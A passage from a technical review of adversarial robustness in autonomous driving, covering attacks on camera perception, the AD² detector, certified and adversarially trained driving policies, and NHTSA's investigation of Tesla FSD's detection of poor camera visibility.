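| Attack | TransFuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | InterFuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, 4 levels | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, 8 levels | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
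| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 100.0 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

Each collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so a score of 60 corresponds to one collision and 21.6 to three. Even when the attacks affected only every 11th frame, or about two frames a second, TransFuser collided with something in all six runs. This supports the paper's conclusion that intermittent perturbations are enough to cause severe failures.

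The individual scores are much less reliable. They all come from a single 1.13-kilometre route, and the paper reports no spread between repeated runs. Under interference at the high setting, TransFuser scored 100 with every 4th frame affected but 21.6 with every 11th. InterFuser scored 100 under three of the attacks but lower in the clean run, where it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues credit InterFuser's safety controller with limiting the damage, but also blame it for the unnecessary stops.

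Their detector, also called AD², runs outside the driving agent. It compares three overlapping camera views with each other and with the previous frame, and labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, while the best earlier detector classified 98.1% correctly. It takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample and has 1.1 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as that earlier detector.

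Zero false alarms in the test set's 1,780 normal samples would still be consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 0.17% at 95% confidence, if the samples are independent. At 72,000 frames an hour, that rate would produce about 120 false alarms an hour. The true rate may be far lower, but only a much larger test could show it.

The AD² detector was trained on the same three attacks used in the test, though on a different route. A method that only flagged images unlike normal ones had an overall accuracy of 40% and never detected the ghost objects. A new kind of attack could therefore be much harder for AD² to detect.

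Sahu and colleagues did not test AD² against an adaptive attacker, and they state that they assume attackers do not know about the detector. They also did not connect the detector to the driving agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether an alarm would have prevented any of the collisions. They suggest switching to a backup controller that parks the car safely, but an attacker could then force a stop by blurring the camera, even if the detector never made a mistake.

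### What a fair test would require

A fair test would let the attacker optimise the harm to the car's driving and the uncertainty signal together. For false confidence, the attacker's problem is

maximise harm(δ), subject to u_t ≤ τ in every frame t and δ being physically possible

Here δ is the perturbation, u_t is the system's uncertainty in frame t, and τ is the uncertainty level at which the system becomes more cautious. Harm must refer to what happens to the car, such as a collision or leaving the lane, rather than an error in perception. To force a stop, the attacker would instead look for the smallest δ that keeps u_t above τ, and the test would measure delay and rear-end collisions.

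The test must run in closed loop and include the fallback, since an alarm that comes too late is useless. It must also compare the policy, under the same attack budget, with the same policy without its estimate and with a defence that needs no estimate. As the junction example shows, an estimate can help a policy on normal roads but harm it under attack.

An attack might be easier to detect if it has to last for many frames. Sato and colleagues' road patch took about 0.9 seconds, or 18 frames, to push a car out of its lane. If an attack keeps the alarm silent in 95% of frames, and the frames are independent, the alarm stays silent through all 18 only about 40% of the time. But consecutive frames are similar, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row to avoid false alarms also makes the attacker's task easier.

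None of the driving studies discussed so far has run this test, and it is unclear whether anyone has. Some recent attacks contain parts of it. *UniAda* (2026) optimises steering and acceleration errors together, and caused an average steering error of 25.6 degrees in one driving model. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) times its disturbances to make a driving policy collide during left turns and motorway merges in a traffic simulator. Neither appears to include the uncertainty signal. Adding it to an attack that already balances two goals seems feasible, but these results don't show how much harm the attack could still do if it also had to keep the uncertainty low.

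### Physical limits, second sensors and adversarial training

Most attacks on uncertainty change a digital image directly, but an attacker on a real road has much less control over the image. Sahu and colleagues argue that an adaptive version of the sound or interference attack would need very precise signals, which background noise would disturb. This is plausible, but it does not apply to their digital attack and is less convincing for a printed patch, which an attacker can refine on a computer before putting it on the road. The patch would still have to work from many distances and in changing light while looking harmless to drivers, and each of these conditions leaves fewer usable patches.

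These limits offer less protection against forced stopping. The attacker only has to make the image unclear, rather than produce a particular wrong answer, and random disturbances can be enough.

A second sensor helps if the attacker can't reach it and the system uses it as an independent check. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident that a false distance would otherwise have caused. But in the AD² tests, TransFuser's laser scanner worked normally throughout and the car crashed anyway, presumably because the network combined the scanner's data with the bad images instead of checking one against the other. A laser scanner also can't detect the colour of a traffic light. If the car stops whenever the two sensors disagree, the attacker can stop it by fooling either one.

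Designers can also make the uncertainty estimate harder for an attacker to change. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that training classifiers on attacked images also narrows the range over which an attacker can shift their uncertainty. They support this with theory and with tests on CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet dataset. They tested entropy rather than epistemic uncertainty, partly because few robust models provide a good epistemic estimate.

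Narrowing the range of entropy an attacker can produce helps only if the range excludes the threshold that triggers caution. Suppose an attacker can move an ordinary network's entropy for one scene between 0.02 and 0.95, and an adversarially trained network's between 0.3 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker can still silence or trigger the alarm in both. With a threshold of 0.7, the attacker can't trigger the trained network's alarm in that scene, but the alarm won't warn of a real problem either unless the entropy rises above 0.7 without an attack. Adversarial training also tends to make networks less confident than they should be, so a car using one might slow down more often on ordinary roads.

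## Choosing the action that is best in the worst case

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) describes a defence called CARRL, which picks the action with the best worst-case outcome within a limit on how far the input can be from the truth. The designer sets this limit in advance, so the policy uses no uncertainty estimate that an attacker could falsify. In simulated encounters with a pedestrian, CARRL reduced collisions under both noise and attack. When the limit was too large, however, the agent ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal.

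### The set of possible true states

CARRL is an addition to a trained deep Q-network policy, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in state s. This value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action now and acts well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. An ordinary Q-network agent takes the action with the highest value at the observed state.

CARRL treats the observed state o as the centre of a box. If εᵢ is the largest possible error in input i, the true states consistent with the observation are

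B(o) = { s : |sᵢ − oᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every input i }

Each input has its own bound, so the agent's goal can have a bound of zero while a pedestrian's position has a bound of 0.1 metres. For each action, CARRL looks for the lowest value anywhere in the box, and it takes the action for which this lowest value is highest:

action = argmaxₐ min_{s in B(o)} Q(s, a)

RIP's worst-case rule compares several models' scores for one observation, whereas CARRL compares many possible states using one model.

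Suppose a car detects a pedestrian standing beside the road. The table gives invented values for two actions.

| | At the observed position | Wide bound | Narrow bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 5 | 4 to 6 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Continue | 8 | −20 to 9 | 6 to 9 |

Continuing looks better at the pedestrian's observed position, but the wide bound also includes positions on the road, where the car would hit the pedestrian if it continued. The worst case under this bound is 4 for braking and −20 for continuing, so the car brakes. Under the narrow bound, the worst case is 4.5 for braking and 6 for continuing, so the car continues.

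The rule ignores how likely each position is. If the pedestrian had a 1% chance of being on the road and was otherwise at the observed position, continuing would be worth 7.7 on average. Assuming braking is worth 5 in either case, a policy that maximised the average would brake only if the chance was above about 11%.

CARRL also produces a certificate, which limits how much value the chosen action can lose compared with the best action for the unknown true state:

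loss ≤ (highest possible value of any action) − (lowest possible value of the chosen action)

Braking under the wide bound loses at most 9 − 4 = 5 points, and continuing under the narrow bound loses at most 9 − 6 = 3. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid a collision. If every action could lead to one, CARRL would still choose an action and the certificate would still be valid.

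### How bounds pass through the network

A box contains infinitely many states, and finding the exact minimum for a neural network generally takes too long for real-time use. CARRL instead calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum by passing ranges through the network one layer at a time.

A typical unit in the network computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, where x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 2. Then z lies between −1 and 3. If the whole range were positive the output would simply be z, and if it were all negative the output would be 0. This range includes both, so CARRL encloses the output between two parallel lines:

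0.75z ≤ output ≤ 0.75(z + 1)

The slope is 3/4, the upper limit divided by the width of the range. The lines are convenient because the lowest value of a linear function over a box has a simple formula. But at z = −1 the lower line gives −0.75, even though the unit can never output a negative number. Doubling the range to −2 through 6 doubles this error to 1.5, and the errors propagate through later layers. In one example with a large box, Everett and colleagues found a lowest value of 0.3 by trying many states, while the calculated bound was 0.16.

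A loose bound matters only if it changes which action ranks highest, and the change isn't always toward caution. If the true worst-case values were 4 for braking and 2 for continuing, but the calculated bounds were 1 and 1.5, CARRL would continue instead of brake. Loose bounds seem to have rarely changed the action in the pedestrian tests, where a slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action more than 99% of the time as long as the assumed error was below 0.1. CARRL's calculation took 1.85 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 for the network alone.

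### Avoiding a pedestrian

In the pedestrian simulation, the agent moves at a constant 1 metre per second and can only steer, choosing among 11 changes of direction of up to 30 degrees either way. It earns 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 0.25 for a collision and gets 0 if it runs out of time. In the main tests, the other agent walks straight towards its own goal without trying to avoid anyone.

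Everett and colleagues perturbed only the other agent's observed position. Their attack shifted it by up to 0.23 metres, in a direction chosen to make the worst action look attractive, and the random noise shifted it by up to about half a metre. Both made the ordinary policy collide much more often. CARRL collided less often as its bound increased, and its average reward rose until the bound reached about 0.1 metres.

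The reward dropped sharply when the bound exceeded about 0.2 metres. With a bound of 2 metres, the agent ran away even though its observations were correct. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019), an earlier version of the work, suggests that a large box contains states unlike any in training, for which the network's values are inaccurate. It adds that an agent with perfect values could also run away or stop if every action might lead to a collision.

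The reward probably encourages this too. Running away gives a reward of 0 and a collision gives −0.25, so the worst-case rule selects running away whenever some state in the box leads to a collision on every route to the goal. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, an agent that maximised its average reward would head for the goal if its chance of getting there was above 20%.

The bound that performs best may not give a guarantee. A guarantee against the strongest attack requires a bound of at least 0.23 metres, where the reward is already falling. But Lütjens and colleagues show a run with noise of up to 0.4 metres in which CARRL avoided a collision with a bound of only 0.1 metres, while the ordinary policy crashed. The extra caution helped even though the certificate did not apply to errors that large.

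A designer could also just treat the pedestrian as larger. Everett and colleagues argue that this is cruder, because the network's values also reflect how the pedestrian is likely to move. In two example situations, enlarging the pedestrian gave lower values than CARRL's bounds did. Everett and colleagues don't report how an agent performs when it treats pedestrians as larger, so it is unclear how much CARRL improves on a simple safety margin.

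### When the certificate doesn't apply

The certificate is valid only if the true state is inside the box. A bound on a pedestrian's position covers a pedestrian whom perception places 20 centimetres too far left, but not one it misses altogether. In the experiment by Grabowsky and colleagues, the simulator deleted whole cars from the agent's map, so no bound on the positions of the remaining cars would have included the true state.

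A small error in camera pixels also doesn't imply a small error in position, because a change of a few brightness levels can make a detector lose a pedestrian. To derive a bound on positions from a bound on pixels, a designer would have to pass pixel ranges through the whole perception network. The bounds tend to get looser with each layer, and OpenPilot's current vision network has 353 million parameters, while the pedestrian policy has two layers of 64 units. A small limit on the change to each pixel also wouldn't cover a road patch, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

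Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on images using the video game Pong. The attacker moved the ball down the screen by as much as 7 pixels, which made the agent place its paddle too low. CARRL moved the ball back up by each possible distance, ran the network on every resulting image and used the worst value for each action. The reward was highest when the assumed shift roughly matched the real one. The method worked because CARRL assumed that only the ball's height could be wrong, which left only a handful of images to check, but a camera image of a road can be wrong in far more ways.

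Another weakness is that the network learned its values from correct observations. Continuing past the pedestrian might be worth 6 partly because the car could still brake a moment later if the pedestrian stepped out. If the attack continues, the car may not detect the pedestrian stepping out. The calculated worst case therefore accounts for only an error in the current observation, and the reward under a continuing attack can be lower than calculated.

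The network's values are also only estimates. Everett and colleagues suggest that if each value could be wrong by up to α, the designer should widen all the ranges by α at each end. This doesn't affect which action CARRL chooses, but it adds 2α to the possible loss. In the example, an α of 1 would raise the limit for braking from 5 points to 7. Nobody knows how to find a reliable α for a large network.

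### Setting the bound from an uncertainty estimate

A fixed bound has to be large enough for fog, which makes it too large for a clear day, but an uncertainty estimate could adjust the bound to the conditions. For a sensor whose errors follow a Gaussian distribution with a known standard deviation σ, Everett and colleagues suggest a bound of 2σ, which covers the error about 95% of the time. They take σ from the sensor's data sheet, but a camera system would have to estimate it for every image. Alarcon Granadeno and Cleland-Huang used a similar rule for the boxes they drew around robots.

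The guarantee would then hold only with some probability. If a scene contains five pedestrians with two coordinates each and the errors are independent, all ten errors are within 2σ only about 63% of the time. Covering all ten 95% of the time would require bounds of about 2.8σ. If any error exceeds its bound, the certificate no longer applies, though the car won't necessarily crash.

Even this weaker guarantee requires a calibrated σ. If fog doubles the real errors while the estimate stays the same, a bound of 2σ covers only one real standard deviation, or 68% of errors in each coordinate. An attacker who can lower the estimate can shrink the box until CARRL behaves almost like the ordinary policy. A minimum size for the box would limit this damage:

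ε = max(ε_min, 2σ)

The fixed guarantee would then hold for errors up to ε_min, however wrong the estimate was. The estimate could only make the car more cautious, but an attacker could still use it to force a stop.

An accurate estimate can also lead to a bound that is too large for the policy to handle. In the earlier example of five dropout runs, a bound of 2σ would be about 3.4 metres, and the pedestrian agent already ran away when the bound was 2 metres. Cars keep larger distances than pedestrians, so the numbers don't transfer directly, but the policy would have to train with large bounds to use them sensibly. Everett and colleagues leave open how to adjust the bound during operation while keeping a guarantee.

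### Training for a whole drive under attack

Instead of adding worst-case reasoning to a finished policy, designers can train the policy to withstand perturbations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, provided the theory that much of this work builds on. In their state-adversarial decision process, the world is in state s, but an attacker shows the policy some other state o from a permitted set B(s). The policy acts on o, and the world changes according to s. Under the strongest attack, the value of a policy satisfies

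V(s) = min_{o in B(s)} E[ reward + γV(next state) ]

where the policy chooses its action from o, and γ discounts future rewards. Because V appears on both sides, the attack continues at every later step, unlike in CARRL's calculation.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy for this problem may have to act partly at random. In their example, the attacker can make a deterministic policy choose the wrong action every time and get no reward, while a random policy still gets some. They also proved that there may be no policy that is best in every state, because doing better in one state can mean doing worse in another.

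They also proved that the loss under attack is limited if the policy's action probabilities barely change across the permitted observations:

loss ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D

R is the largest possible reward in one step, and D is the largest change in the action probabilities, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 19,800 · R · D. But total discounted reward always lies between −100R and 100R, so no loss can exceed 200R. The formula therefore gives a tighter limit only if D is below about 0.01. It is more useful as a reason to train for consistent actions than as a safety guarantee.

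Their training method adds a penalty for the largest change in action that a permitted perturbation can cause. On a simulated walking humanoid, the strongest of five attacks cut an ordinary PPO agent's reward from 5,271 to 884. An agent trained with the penalty earned 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest attack. An agent trained without the penalty but attacked during half of its training earned only 234, even in tests without an attack.

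In Pong, one version of the method still won every point when an attacker could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. Yet bounds of the same general type as CARRL's were so loose that they could certify practically none of its actions as safe from change. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version using the bounds, which is one way to make a network easier to certify.

Stronger attacks exposed the limits of methods that rely on consistent actions, and researchers then began alternating between training the policy and training a learned attacker, according to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025).

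### IGCARL: training against an attacker that plans ahead

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei et al., 2025) applies this approach to driving. Its system, IGCARL, learns to turn left across oncoming traffic in the SUMO traffic simulator, controlling only acceleration. It receives the car's speed and heading and the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles, but no camera images or uncertainty estimate.

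The attacker is itself a reinforcement-learning agent. It receives a reward only when the car crashes, not for making the drive slow or uncomfortable. At each step it picks a target acceleration for the car, then makes 50 small adjustments to the observation to push the policy towards that target. It can plan a series of small errors that together lead to a crash.

The driving agent trains under this attack with two constraints. One keeps its estimated collision risk low when the observation is correct. The other keeps its actions under attack close to those it would take without the attack. If the agent breaks a constraint, training increases the penalty for doing so.

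The table shows the percentage of successful turns. SAC is an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, FNI adds safety measures to training, and DARRL trains against an attacker that looks only one step ahead.

| Largest change to the observation | SAC | FNI | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 99.2 | 90.4 | 97.4 | 96.0 |
| 0.03 | 35.4 | 50.3 | 57.3 | 74.5 |
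| 0.05 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 68.2 | 87.2 |

IGCARL did clearly better under the two stronger attacks, but ordinary SAC did best under the weakest one. The paper's claim of at least 27.9% more success is a relative figure. At 0.05, the difference from DARRL is 19 percentage points. Without an attack, IGCARL drove about 4% slower than the fastest method.

IGCARL and DARRL both did better at 0.05 than at 0.03, which is odd because an attacker who may change the observation by 0.05 can also make any smaller change. A fixed policy therefore can't be safer against the strongest possible attack at 0.05. Either Fan and colleagues trained separate policies for each level, or their attack missed some of the most harmful changes. If the attack missed some, IGCARL's real worst-case success rate at 0.05 would be no higher than the 74.5% measured at 0.03. The test attack also appears to be the kind that IGCARL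 trained against, which gives it an advantage over the other methods.

For random noise, Fan and colleagues report only how much the chosen action changed, not success or collision rates. The change was never more than 0.15 for IGCARL but occasionally exceeded 0.2 for DARRL. Small changes in action are weak evidence of safety, since a policy that always accelerated would show no change at all. In their tests, TD3, another ordinary method, had the most stable actions of the baselines under small perturbations but succeeded in only about 5% of turns under the strongest attack.

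*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a different method that is also called CARRL. Under the strongest attack tested, this method succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the best alternative. Both papers show that training against attacks can help a driving policy a great deal, but many attacked drives still fail.

### Robust training on camera images

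In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict a steering angle directly from a camera image. They used nine basic corruptions, including blur, noise, distortion and changes in colour and brightness. In each round of training, their program found the severity at which each corruption most lowered the network's accuracy, then added images corrupted to that degree to the training data. A final stage used only clean images and stopped if accuracy on corrupted images began to fall.

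The table shows the remaining steering error on one set of recorded drives, as a percentage of the original network's error. The unfamiliar corruptions included snow, fog and frost, none of which appeared in training.

| Training | One corruption | Several combined | Unfamiliar corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| All damaged images | 51 | 76 | 82 |
| Most harmful severities | 37 | 54 | 62 |

Simply training on all the damaged images produced much of the improvement, at least for single corruptions. Choosing the most harmful severities helped further, although part of that gain came from an extra network branch that analyses image frequencies. The benefit was smaller but still substantial for unfamiliar corruptions, which is encouraging because a designer can't anticipate every kind of dirt or weather. These results are open-loop, so they don't show whether the car would stay in its lane.

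### Robust training or an uncertainty estimate?

No published study appears to have compared an adversarially trained driving policy with an uncertainty-aware one on the same perturbations. None of the baselines that Fan and colleagues describe receives an uncertainty estimate, and Shen and colleagues compare their method only with other training methods. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a study of drones with unreliable satellite positioning, suggests that safeguards during operation could either complement or replace robust training. It is still unclear which is true for cars.

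The closest evidence is contradictory. It compares policies trained on random errors with and without extra information about those errors. Policies with the extra information completed fewer drives in the CARLA experiment by Grabowsky and colleagues, but had fewer failures in the robot tests by Alarcon Granadeno and Cleland-Huang. Neither experiment included an attacker or camera images.

The two approaches likely have different strengths. Robust training works well when the same action is acceptable for every state that could have produced the observation, such as when a small error slightly shifts a car's apparent position. It cannot recover missing information, such as whether a car is hidden at the junction with the blocked view. A warning flag can supply some of that information, but only if no attacker suppresses it.

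## Tesla's detection of poor camera visibility and the US investigation

Tesla's cars have a real counterpart to the warning flag at the junction. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and that a human driver must supervise. Its software is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has degraded the camera images, and then warn the driver. The US regulator NHTSA is investigating whether this works. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, the system either didn't recognise the conditions or warned the driver only immediately before impact. These crashes are evidence that such failures happen, but they can't be used to work out how common the failures are.

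### From four crashes to 3.2 million vehicles

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly caused an injury. The agency initially examined whether FSD could detect and respond to poor visibility. It sent Tesla its first questions that November in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024).

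On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed second stage of a defect investigation. An upgrade can lead to a recall, but it does not mean NHTSA has found the cars defective. NHTSA's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. It includes models up to 2026 instead of 2024, which probably explains most of the increase. NHTSA also narrowed its focus to whether FSD can detect that its cameras are degraded and alert the driver in time to respond.

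NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests on 2 July 2026 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with a deadline of 12 August. Tesla asked for more time on eight of them, including those for details of each crash and of the alerts drivers receive. NHTSA extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September in *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

By early December 2026, there was no sign of a recall, and NHTSA did not appear to have closed the investigation or published Tesla's answers. The public may never see all of them. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), no public version of an earlier Tesla reply exists because the company requested confidential treatment for all of it.

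### What the detection is meant to do

Tesla built the degradation detection when it began removing radar from its system in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. Its design is not public. NHTSA asks Tesla for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, and for the number of correct and false detections by two versions of the software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". These requests suggest a trigger like the lane-centering alarm that Jiao and colleagues built.

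When a fog bank comes into view, the software has to recognise it, decide whether FSD should stay engaged and alert the driver, who then has to understand the alert and take over. NHTSA asks how long the software's steps take, counted from when the obstruction first comes into view, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

A more sensitive threshold would catch more fog but also cause more needless alerts and braking. NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether the changes made the system miss more real problems. On the day it sent these questions, the agency closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. It cited a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That decision doesn't show that needless braking would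 also be a low hazard in fog, where the driver behind has less time to react.

In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. A quiet alert may be reasonable if it appears early and often, but it is a poor way to get a driver to brake immediately. The change cannot have contributed to the fatal crash, which happened in November 2023.

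### Findings, claims and allegations

NHTSA's most serious finding is that FSD failed to detect common road conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The simulated driver in the experiment by Grabowsky and colleagues received a correct warning about its missing cars, whereas FSD's warnings were late or absent.

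The total was nine crashes when the investigation was upgraded. Tesla has since changed the software, and its own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine had it been installed. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented three crashes, since an alert half a second earlier would also count as an effect. It also implies that Tesla identified no likely effect in the other six.

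Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

According to NHTSA's summary of the first stage, Tesla also announced "direct photon-counting" in April 2025 and said it eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Cameras normally process raw sensor readings into an image and can lose detail in very bright areas, so working from the raw readings might well help with glare. It is less clear how this could remove the effects of fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results and for an assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

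NHTSA also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but without the document's contents it is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

Newer software may perform better. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), an August 2026 version of FSD improves understanding in low-visibility scenarios. The company's description in Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* says that version 15, released that autumn, adapts better to bad weather. Neither description gives test results for fog, dust or glare, and better driving doesn't necessarily mean a better warning.

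### Why nine crashes don't give a crash rate

FSD's crash rate in poor visibility should be calculated from the distance it has driven in glare, fog and dust. Nine crashes would be one every 1.1 million miles if that distance were 10 million miles, or one every 111 million if it were a billion. Dividing the crashes by 3.2 million vehicles would not give a meaningful rate, because many of those cars may seldom use FSD and most driving takes place in good visibility. Whether the rate is bad also depends on how often human drivers crash in the same conditions.

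Sales figures can't fill the gap because they don't measure how far customers drive. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in December 2026 that FSD had 1.7 million paying customers. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode from July 2024 onward. That would help, though the request does not separate clear weather from fog and covers only months after the fatal crash.

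The count of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office went further, alleging in a letter that Tesla's data may miss some of the most serious crashes because a badly damaged car can't transmit anything. But nobody has shown that poor visibility caused all nine crashes, or that an alert driver with an earlier warning would have avoided them. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that it calls "potentially related".

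Even if the count of nine crashes were complete, it would give only a rough estimate of the crash rate. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, nine observed crashes are consistent with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 over the same distance.

Crash reports also leave out cases where the detection worked, because if FSD recognises a fog bank and the driver takes over, there is no crash to report. Investigators therefore can't yet tell whether the detection misses dangerous fog often or rarely. Tesla's counts of correct and missed detections would help to answer this, provided its test images resemble the conditions in which the cars crashed.

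### How much time a warning has to give

The stopping rule given earlier, v · t + v² / (2a) ≤ d, limits a car's speed v by its reaction time t, its braking a and the distance d it can see. Solving for the highest safe speed gives

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With a visible distance of 60 metres and hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, a system that reacts in 0.5 seconds can drive at up to 24 metres per second (86 km/h) and still stop within the distance it can see. If a driver has to take over and needs 2.5 seconds, the limit is 15.7 metres per second (57 km/h). On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the limits fall to 17.5 metres per second for the system and 12.9 for the driver.

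A speed that is safe for automatic braking can be far too fast for a handover to the driver. At 24 metres per second, a car covers 60 metres in 2.5 seconds, so a driver alerted when an obstacle appears at that distance reaches it before starting to brake. The table compares several responses to a stationary obstacle that becomes visible at 60 metres, with all times measured from that moment.

| Initial speed | Response | Speed at the obstacle |
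|---|---|---|
| 86 km/h | Car brakes hard after 0.5 s | 0 |
| 86 km/h | Car brakes moderately (4 m/s²) after 0.5 s, driver brakes hard after 2.5 s | 46 km/h |
| 86 km/h | Car brakes gently (2 m/s²) after 0.5 s, driver brakes hard after 2.5 s | 68 km/h |
| 86 km/h | Alert only, driver brakes hard after 2.5 s | 86 km/h |
| 57 km/h | Alert only, driver brakes hard after 2.5 s | 0 |

The first three responses require the car to detect the obstacle, and in some of the crashes FSD detected it too late or not at all. Recognising the fog itself is more useful because the car can slow down before there is anything to avoid.

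Slowing down also takes distance. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that slows gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs 81 metres to reach 24 metres per second and about 160 metres to reach 16. If it starts slowing only after entering the fog, it spends the first 3 to 7 seconds driving too fast for what it can detect.

Faster computing helps much less. In its August release notes, Tesla claims a 20% faster reaction time. If that cut t from 0.5 to 0.4 seconds, the safe speed would rise only from 24 to 24.5 metres per second. The driver's reaction time matters much more. A driver who overlooks a silent yellow alert and takes 5 seconds to react instead of 2.5 can take over safely only below about 10 metres per second, or 37 km/h.

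An error in d can also cancel the advantage of automatic braking. A speed of 30 metres per second appears safe if the software assumes a visible distance of 120 metres. But if the true distance is 60 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 68 km/h, even though it brakes hard after half a second. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. With those figures, anyone could check whether the system's speed suited the conditions.

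### Slowing down, alerting the driver or stopping

Slowing early leaves the most options because it gives the car and the driver more time, and a false alarm causes only a short delay. The main danger is being hit from behind. If the following driver can also see only 60 metres, needs 2.5 seconds to react and brakes equally hard, they can avoid a collision only if they are travelling no more than 15.7 metres per second faster than the car ahead. A car that keeps moving at 36 km/h is therefore safe from a follower travelling at up to about 93 km/h, while a car that has stopped in its lane is safe only from followers below 57 km/h.

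A stopped car is easier to avoid when only the camera is affected. If there is mud on the lens on a clear day, the drivers behind can see normally. In fog, or with the sun low ahead, they probably can't see well either. Stopping on the shoulder is usually better than stopping in a lane, if the car can still detect the shoulder.

A car that stops on a freeway risks being hit. In October 2025, other vehicles hit two Teslas that had stopped on freeways, one in Arizona and one in Florida, and both crashes were fatal. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* relays reporting by the website Electrek that a driver-assistance system was active in both cases. Nobody outside the investigations knows why the cars stopped. TechRadar mentions that the cars may have braked falsely, or that the drivers may have fallen asleep or become ill, in which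 case the system may have stopped the cars on purpose. There is no evidence that fog or glare played a part. If a car stops automatically when its camera can't see, an attacker could also force it to stop by blinding the camera.

Alerting the driver avoids an unexpected stop, but it relies on the driver watching the road. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes how drivers become less vigilant when a system handles routine driving well. It reports an October 2026 crash in California after which a driver told police that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. If his account is correct, a warning would have had to wake him before he could respond. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nothing shows that poor visibility was involved.

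Tesla's messages may make drivers less ready to take over. In 2025, NHTSA raised concerns about messages that recommend using FSD when a driver may be unable to supervise continuously. In its 2026 letter, NHTSA listed public statements by Tesla and Musk, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each was accurate. Version 15 also relaxes the monitoring of driver attention in its faster driving profiles, according to UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*. By the formula above, the driver must react more quickly at higher speeds, so these profiles should have stricter monitoring unless the car slows itself when visibility falls.

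### Rules for cars without an attentive driver

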